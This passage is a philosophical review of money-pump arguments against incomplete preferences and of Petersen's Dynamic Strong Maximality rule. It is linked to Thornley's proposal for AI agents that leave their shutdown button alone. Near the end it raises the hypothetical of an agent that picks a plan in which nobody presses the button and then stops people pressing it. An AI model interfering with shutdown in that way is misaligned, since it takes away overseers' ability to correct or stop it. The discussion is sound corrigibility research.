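4. At offer 1 it can have A− for certain, or go on to what is in effect a choice between A−− and B. Precaution requires it to take A−.
5. It has now paid for A, which it would have kept by declining everything. This violates the *Principle of Unexploitability*: an agent that knows the set-up must not end up with a souring of what it would have had by walking away from every offer.
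6. If this tree is possible, Preferential Invulnerability implies that the agent's preferences are irrational in every situation.

Steps 3 and 4 use backward induction, which critics often attack for assuming that an agent would still trust its own rationality after making a mistake. Gustafsson avoids that assumption. He shows that the agent cannot reach offer 4 without an irrational choice, then shows the same for offer 3 and then for offer 2. At each stage he assumes only that the agent is rational, and trusts itself to be, at nodes it can reach without a mistake. He can also make the loss large by repeating the scheme many times, provided that small differences in money don't close the gaps.

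The conclusion doesn't require an agent to have compared every pair of prospects, because Gustafsson understands a preference as a disposition to rank two prospects if one were to compare them. Similarly, a calculator doesn't need to store every sum it might have to do. This account of preference answers Aumann's worry about choices that never arise, but not his example of the cocoa drinker, who has made the comparison and still has no ranking.

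In the dean's pump, the candidate would eventually have to refuse a post he prefers to remain a full professor without paying. The agent with gaps, however, can decline all four offers without ever refusing something it prefers to A. Its preferences alone do not force it to pay, and this pump is forcing only if rationality requires Precaution.

### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he points out that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. His policy conflicts with the use of Separability at offer 4. By then the agent has turned down B, so it refuses B− and keeps A. It has no risk to guard against at offer 3. At offer 2 it has already turned down A−, so it refuses A−−.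 Once it knows this, it has no reason to pay at offer 1.

The policy never makes an agent with transitive preferences choose something worse over something better, because if it excludes an option for being worse than another, it also excludes everything worse than that option. At least in finite trees without chance, the agent can also avoid running out of permitted options. It can pick an outcome to which it prefers nothing else in the tree and head for it, because it will not have turned down anything better along the way.

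Gustafsson would classify this as a form of resolute choice, and he has a separate objection to each of his six versions:

- An agent that follows its plan against its present preference acts irrationally. The plan may have been better than having no plan, but the alternative is now a deviation that the agent prefers.
- An agent whose plan changes its preferences has escaped by giving up the very preferences that the argument criticizes.
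- An agent whose plan makes it unable to deviate had an additional option, like Odysseus's ropes, that was not in the original tree. An exploiter could also attach a cost to that option.
- An agent with a second-order preference for steadfastness should count it among its ordinary preferences, since the axioms concern everything it cares about.
- An agent that counts keeping to its plan as part of the outcome cares about something irrelevant. What it could have had earlier is a sunk cost.
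- An agent that keeps to its plan unless it prefers to deviate does nothing wrong, but Gustafsson cannot see why deviating would be irrational.

Only the last objection matters much here, because an agent with gaps in its preferences can keep to its plan without going against or changing them. Gustafsson accepts that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required agents to keep to their plans in such cases, but he denies that rationality requires this. Suppose the agent planned to keep A and has reached offer 4. It left B− out of its plans only because B was available, and B no longer is.

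He is probably right that taking B− would not be irrational at that point. But keeping A would not be irrational either, so an agent that follows Thornley's policy makes no mistake at offer 4, even by Gustafsson's standards. How much this helps depends on which of two claims is at issue, since Thornley distinguishes the claim that rationality requires complete preferences from the claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have them. The claim about artificial agents can be resisted if an agent could have incomplete preferences, follow the policy and lose nothing. Resisting the claim about rationality also requires rejecting Precaution, under which declining A− was already a mistake, however safely the agent would have chosen afterwards.

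### Avoiding a choice that would do no harm

Precaution is hard to believe when the agent knows what it will do. If it is sure that it will take B, then giving up A gets it B, even though A− will also be on offer. It's hard to see why the agent would be irrational to give up A when it will lose nothing by doing so. It seems more natural that the agent should be as cautious as its predictions warrant.

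In 2016, Gustafsson held the more lenient view that giving up A was permissible if the agent went on to take B, and irrational if it went on to take A−. He now rejects this because it would let a later choice determine whether an earlier one was rational. That is a fair objection to his old view, but it doesn't apply to a view based on the agent's predictions, because the agent already has them when it gives up A.

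Someone who holds the prediction-based view still has to say which other step of the derivation fails. Suppose the agent gives up A, reasonably expecting to take B, but then takes A−. On this view, both choices were rational. Either the whole sequence was rational, which contradicts the Irrationality of Single Sourings, or it was irrational without containing an irrational choice, which contradicts Rational Decomposition.

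Rabinowicz has suggested a counterexample to Rational Decomposition. An agent is undecided between two complete rankings, one with B above A and A above A−, the other with A above A− and A− above B. Trading A for B is acceptable on the first ranking and trading B for A− is acceptable on the second, but neither ranking makes both trades acceptable. To make the case work for an agent that looks ahead, he adds that the agent is wrongly confident that it will take B. Gustafsson replies that if only the sequence is irrational, the agent never reaches a choice where that irrationality could steer it away from completing the sequence. One could say that the final choice is wrong because it completes a bad sequence, but then the agent has to take its past into account, and the objection becomes much like Thornley's.

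### Can it be rational to pump oneself?

*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* rejects the assumption that the loss is irrational. The paper compares two situations. In the first, an agent chooses B over A+, a slightly better version of A, and can then swap B for A. In the second, it chooses A over B+, a slightly better version of B, and can then swap A for B. If a sequence that ends in a sure loss is less rational than one that does not, the agent has to keep B in the first situation and A in the second, even though its final choice both times is between A and B, which it cannot compare.

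Only the options the agent has turned down could explain the difference, and on the paper's account, using them would be the sunk-cost fallacy. The money already spent on a half-finished canal is no reason to complete it. The agent may use its past to break a tie, as it might use a coin, but rationality can't require it to.

The paper therefore accepts principles close to Separability and Rational Decomposition, and gives up the claim that pumping oneself is less rational than avoiding it. Gustafsson instead blames the agent's first choice. That would not help here, because in each situation the agent makes the same first choice whether the sequence ends in a loss or avoids one.

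Gustafsson discusses a similar tree, taken from Hammond, but does not count it as plausible exploitation, because the exploiter may merely swap B for a version of A. He also denies that ending up with X− when one could have had X is enough to show irrationality. In some infinite series of offers, each slightly better than the last, even an agent with impeccable preferences must forgo a sure benefit.

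This causes some difficulty for his own argument at offer 3. An agent that declines B and then takes B− has not paid for something it could have kept, because it started with A, but Precaution depends on this sequence being irrational. Gustafsson can reply that the Irrationality of Single Sourings covers only trees with two choices, so infinite series are no counterexample. But then the principle has to be convincing for those short trees without appealing to exploitation.

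The paper's positive case comes from game theory. Imagine two parents with the same incomplete preferences about what their child should drink. The first chooses coffee or tea, and the second then either keeps that drink or swaps it for a slightly worse version of the one the first turned down. If the first chooses coffee and the second swaps, the child gets the worse tea, although the better tea was available. Neither parent could have got a drink they preferred by changing only their own choice, so the paper concludes that neither was irrational. It concludes that the same is true of one person who makes both choices.

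Gustafsson responds to a similar comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He says those players want different things, whereas the same person at different times, with constant preferences, should be able to coordinate. The parents also want the same things, so his answer does not show that their case differs from the single person's. But it does suggest a criticism of the parents. The second parent knows what the first turned down and could avoid the loss without giving anything up. Ignoring this does not seem perfectly sensible, even if no preference counts against it. The paper mentions in a note that one might be tempted to call such an agent less rational precisely because nothing forces it into the loss.

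### Transitivity without completeness

Rejecting the argument for completeness can also undermine the money-pump argument for transitivity. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, considers someone who is unwilling to judge either a career as a clarinettist or a career in law at least as preferred as the other. Her preferences may have a gap, so that she neither prefers one career nor is indifferent between them. Or they may be complete but indeterminate, so that she either prefers one or is indifferent, but it is unsettled which. Gustafsson argues that the money pump for transitivity works if rational preferences must be complete and may be indeterminate, but fails if they may have gaps.

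A simple case suggests why a money pump can fail against an agent with preference gaps. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but has a gap between X and Z. An exploiter might try to move the agent from X to Z, then charge it for going back to Y and on to X. The agent's preferences do not require it to accept Z, and it will refuse if it looks ahead.

Bradley's teacher, who violates transitivity by leaving one pair of students unranked, is in a similar position. Gustafsson's 2022 book rejects such preferences only because they are incomplete, so if the argument for completeness fails, his case against her preferences fails too. His argument against strict cycles does not assume completeness, so it still applies to the candidate in the dean's office.

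## What does Petersen take from this literature, and what does he change?

Petersen's agent also takes account of options it has passed up, but he builds this into a general rule for choosing between plans. He wanted to defend Thornley's proposal for AI systems that let people shut them down. Thornley wants an agent to have no preference between courses of events that differ in when people press its shutdown button. If its preferences were complete, it would strictly prefer some of these to others, which would give it a reason to interfere with the button.

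In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with incomplete preferences does worse than it could. They imagine one that won't swap an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. Wentworth once saw nothing wrong with this, but he now thinks such an agent could do better, even by its original preferences, if it committed itself to more complete ones.

Suppose the agent has A, can swap it for B, and can then swap B for A+, a slightly better version of A. If it trades only when it prefers what it is offered to what it has, it keeps A and never gets A+. Completing its preferences could solve this, but so could looking ahead and accepting B in order to get A+. Petersen therefore attributes the loss to the agent's choice rule and proposes a different one.

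### Dynamic Strong Maximality

A plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice it may still face. Petersen starts from strong maximality, the rule that Bradley proposed for single menus, and adds a condition about the past. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), a plan is permissible at a node if and only if:

- (a) strong maximality permits it, given all the plans available at that node, and
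- (b) no other plan that satisfies (a) was more choiceworthy earlier in the tree.

One plan was more choiceworthy than another if strong maximality permitted the first but not the second.

At the start of the two-step tree, the agent can plan to end up with A, B or A−. Strong maximality permits the plans for A and B. If the agent gives up A, only B and A− remain, and both satisfy condition (a). But B was acceptable at the start and A− was not, so condition (b) rules out A−.

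The opening summary of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* describes the rule more loosely, as excluding any plan that a currently acceptable plan strictly dominated earlier. That version would not exclude A−, because the only other plan left is to take B, which the agent never preferred to A−. The plan that was better than A− led to A, which is no longer available.

Condition (b) makes up for strong maximality's lack of a property Petersen calls Set Expansion. If a rule permits two options from a small menu, and permits one of them from a larger menu containing both, Set Expansion requires it to permit the other from the larger menu too. Strong maximality permits both B and A− when they are the only options, but only B once A is added. An agent that has moved from the larger menu to the smaller one can therefore accept an option that it would have rejected before. DSM removes such an option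 if another currently acceptable one was acceptable all along.

Condition (b) only selects among plans that already satisfy (a), so DSM never requires the agent to act against its present preferences. It also always leaves the agent at least one permissible plan. Suppose the agent turns down A by mistake and can then choose only between A− and A−−. Thornley's policy forbids both because they are worse than A, but DSM permits A−.

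### The six propositions

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works against it, and opportunistic if non-forcing money pumps also fail. An opportunistic agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Petersen does not assume that one account of planning is correct, and proves separate results for different ways of choosing.

| Proposition | How the agent chooses | Assumptions | Result |
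|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myopically, with strong maximality | No chance, Suzumura consistency | It is unexploitable |
| 2 | Naively, with DSM | No chance, Suzumura consistency | Its earlier and later judgements of plans agree |
| 3 | Naively, with DSM | Material Planning, Preference Stability, Plan-Independent Probabilities | The same agreement holds under uncertainty |
| 4 | By backward induction with splitting and strong maximality | Suzumura consistency | It may fail to be opportunistic |
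| 5 | By backward induction with splitting and DSM | No chance, Suzumura consistency | It reaches an outcome that is strongly maximal in the whole tree |
| 6 | By backward induction with DSM | Material Planning, Preference Stability | Its earlier and later judgements agree under uncertainty |

Proposition 1 follows almost directly from Suzumura consistency. Petersen calls a pump forcing only if the agent's preferences require it to take every step. Such a pump could leave a myopic agent with something worse than it started with only if the agent's preferences contained a cycle of the kind that Suzumura consistency forbids. The proposition doesn't answer Gustafsson, because his four-offer pump relies on further principles of rationality and on an agent that looks ahead.

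Proposition 2 is more useful. If a plan is acceptable at the start, it stays acceptable as the agent carries it out, and if a plan is acceptable later, the agent would have accepted it at the start. The reasoning is short:

1. The agent sets out on some plan p that strong maximality permits at the start.
2. Moving through the tree only removes options. Removing options never makes an acceptable one unacceptable, so p still satisfies condition (a).
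3. No other plan can have been more choiceworthy than p at the start, so p satisfies condition (b) as well.
4. If another plan was not acceptable at the start, p was more choiceworthy, so condition (b) excludes that plan.

The agent can therefore reach all the outcomes that are strongly maximal in the whole tree, and no others. In Gustafsson's four-offer tree, these are A and B. The agent declines the first two offers, then either takes B or keeps A. If it reaches the last offer, it refuses B−. Petersen finds this result unsurprising when no chance is involved.

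When the decision tree includes chance events, Petersen needs three assumptions. Under Material Planning, a plan is a list of what to do after each possible result of a chance event, and the agent values it by the probability-weighted average of those continuations. Preference Stability requires that the agent's preferences between plans stay the same as it moves through the tree. Plan-Independent Probabilities requires that the chance of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

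Petersen gives the agent a set of desirability functions. The agent weakly prefers one plan to another when every function ranks it at least as high, as in the theorem of Dubra and colleagues. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) credits the economist Truman Bewley with a similar rule for several probability functions. Petersen relies on a theorem from Bradley's later work that allows both desirability and probability functions to differ, but he assumes a single probability function throughout. His results under uncertainty therefore do not cover an agent whose preferences are incomplete because it cannot settle on probabilities.

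Plan-Independent Probabilities fails if someone can predict what the agent will do. Suppose a predictor puts a large prize in a transparent box only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller prize behind. Before the prediction, a naive agent may plan to leave the smaller prize, but once it sees the large one, it would rather take both. This happens with complete preferences too, so the problem is not specific to preferential gaps.

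Sophisticated choice avoids that assumption, but the simplest form of splitting, which accepts any plan that results from at least one copy of the tree, can fail even with transitive preferences. Suppose the agent can take A− now, or wait and choose between A and B. In the copy where it would later take B, its choice now is between A− and B, so it may take A− even though it could have had A. Petersen describes a version in which the agent also compares the results from the different copies. This rules out A−, because the other copy yields A.

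Even this version can fail if preferences are Suzumura consistent but not transitive. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y, is indifferent between Y and Z, and cannot compare X with Z. It can take Z now, or wait and choose between X and Y. It predicts that it would choose X over Y, so it compares only X with Z and may take Z. But if it chose from all three options at once, strong maximality would permit only X, because it removes Y and then Z. Backward induction removes Y before Y can be used to rule out Z. This is the kind of failure behind Proposition 4, although one could doubt that taking Z is a loss, since the agent does not prefer X to Z.

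DSM excludes Z at the first node because condition (a) takes account of all available plans, including the one that leads to Y. Proposition 5 extends this to all finite trees without chance. Proposition 6 covers uncertainty without assuming that probabilities are independent of plans. In the predictor example, a sophisticated agent foresees that it would take both prizes. It may get less than a resolute agent would, but its choices match its plans.

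Petersen omits the formal proofs for resolute choice. A resolute agent carries out a plan that was acceptable at the start, so it cannot end up with something it should have rejected at that point.

### Giving up separability

Petersen's trees come from an edited version of Hammond's framework, but his rule does not satisfy all of Hammond's premises. It always permits some choice. When no chance is involved, it leads to the same outcomes in any two trees that make the same outcomes available, since the agent can reach exactly those that are strongly maximal. But it gives up the premise that the choices permitted in a subtree are the same as if that subtree were the whole tree. The agent may take A− if it starts with a choice between B and A−, but not if it reaches that choice by giving up A.

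Hammond's complaint about memory therefore applies, but the agent has to remember little: which of its remaining plans were acceptable at the start, rather than everything it has passed up. His other complaint, that the problem may have begun before the tree does, is harder to answer. Petersen proposes that an agent that discovers new choices after reaching the apparent end of a tree should join the old tree to the new one and apply the rule to the whole. This helps only if the agent knows where the first tree began.

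DSM has more in common with McClennen's resolute choice, because how the agent judged its plans at the start limits what it may do later. But DSM doesn't tie the agent to a single plan. Suppose B and another prospect C are both available after the agent gives up A, and it can't compare any of the three. If it set out for B, it may still switch to C, whereas a resolute agent would have to take B. DSM also never requires the agent to choose against its present preferences, which Petersen says resolute choice may require. He attributes this description of resoluteness to Gauthier.

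The comparison with Gustafsson turns on whether DSM is a requirement of rationality or just a good policy. If it is a requirement, Petersen can keep most of the principles that Gustafsson uses to derive Precaution:

- Giving up A and then taking A− is irrational, as *the Irrationality of Single Sourings* implies.
- The sequence contains an irrational choice, namely taking A−, so *Rational Decomposition* holds.
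- Giving up A is permissible whatever the agent later does, which is compatible with *Future-Choice Independence*.
- Taking A− is irrational only because A was available earlier. This contradicts *Decision-Tree Separability*.

We have to reject only Separability, and Precaution with it. If DSM is merely a policy that an agent may adopt, taking A− need not be irrational. The derivation then still counts against giving up A, even for an agent certain to take B, unless one of the other principles is false. Gustafsson can also repeat his objection to the mildest form of resolute choice. Petersen's propositions show that following DSM prevents losses, but not that rationality requires it. As with Thornley's policy, this may not matter to someone designing an artificial agent.

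### Why not just maximize a utility function?

An agent could avoid dominated plans more simply by picking one of Aumann's one-way utility functions and maximizing its expected value throughout. The agent would also satisfy separability and would not need to remember which options it had passed up.

DSM gives the agent more freedom than following a single chosen function would. If the chosen function ranks A above B, the agent always takes A when those are the options, and also takes A− over B if the souring is small enough. DSM permits either choice in both cases. Picking a new function for each tree would still be more restrictive than DSM, which also permits options that no such function selects, like the fruit consumer's mixed bundle.

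This freedom doesn't help someone who only wants to avoid losses. It matters if the preference gaps are worth preserving, as they are in Thornley's proposal, because an agent that maximized a single utility function would generally have some reason to influence when people press the shutdown button.

Aumann is missing from the post's reference list, but his doubts about completeness open the PhilPeople abstract of the journal version, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, which Petersen lists as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. Petersen then points out that these doubts may conflict with the common view that rationality requires dynamic consistency, even in ordinary problems where preferences never change. He characterises the most permissive rule of a certain kind for incomplete but transitive preferences.

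Transitivity is a stronger assumption than the Suzumura consistency used in much of the post. With transitive preferences, strong maximality is the same as ordinary maximality, so DSM no longer needs Bradley's amendment. The post already uses transitivity for agents that discover new options. The earlier agent, which prefers X to Y, is indifferent between Y and Z, and cannot compare X with Z, may choose Z over X and then discover that it can swap Z for Y. In the enlarged problem, only X is strongly maximal, and X is no longer available. Transitive preferences prevent this because the agent would have preferred X to Z from the start.

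### Do the preferences become complete in practice?

An agent might follow DSM, avoid every loss, and still come to behave as if it had no gaps, which Petersen calls *trammelling*. In a part of the post written with Eric Chen, he argues that this does not happen when the agent knows its decision tree or has beliefs about it. They describe a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it walks towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have set out for the water.

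Unexpected options are harder to deal with. Suppose the agent chooses B over A, expecting no further choices, and then learns it can swap B for A−. If it applies DSM to the combined tree, it must keep B, although it cannot compare B with A−. Petersen accepts that this is a form of trammelling, but proves a limit on it for trees without chance. Suppose preferences are transitive and the prospects divide into classes, so that two prospects are comparable exactly when they belong to the same class. The agent may then choose any of the best members of different classes, however many new options appear. In the running example, it can always choose either A or B when both are available.

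The division into classes is a strong assumption. The consumer of apples and oranges doesn't satisfy it, because she can compare (1,1) with both (3,1) and (1,2) but can't compare (3,1) with (1,2). The assumption fits the shutdown problem better, provided the agent can compare courses of events only when the button is pressed at the same time in each.

In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that DSM merely moves the trammelling to the start. The agent somehow picks one of its acceptable plans, then behaves as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan. For the shutdown problem, he cares about what the agent does, so it helps little that other actions were also permissible. An agent might settle on a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then stop people from pressing it.

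Petersen replied that making a choice does not complete the agent's preferences. If it picks B from a menu of A, A+ and B, we can't conclude that it prefers B to A+, since it might pick A+ if offered the same menu again. He agreed that having several permissible plans doesn't by itself make an agent safe to shut down. This matters because Thornley's proposal needs an agent that doesn't mind shifting probability between different shutdown times, and Thornley adds further requirements to determine how that agent acts.

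Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a preference. Lederman mentions a distinction between psychological preferences, which can naturally be incomplete, and preferences revealed by choice, which cannot. Petersen is right that one choice reveals little about psychological preferences. But Wentworth's point about behaviour still holds, because any single path that DSM permits is also optimal under some complete ranking. Petersen's "next time" is a new problem only if the agent did not foresee it. If the agent foresaw it, both choices belong to one decision tree, and the agent may have settled them together at the start.

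Wentworth later restated the question as whether the agent's behaviour would show a stable gap, in which it would pay neither to have the button pressed nor to prevent this. Another commenter raised a difficulty with the tree in which the agent can keep A, or swap it for B and then perhaps for A+. DSM forbids keeping A because A+ is available, so the agent must first swap to B, although it does not prefer B to A. If people press the button in B but not in A, DSM requires the agent to take a step that affects the button. Petersen answered that the agent may end up with either B or A+, so neither is mandatory. That is true of the outcomes, but the swap to B is still mandatory. Thornley's other requirements might prevent such steps, but Petersen said he had not yet formally described an agent that satisfies both them and DSM.
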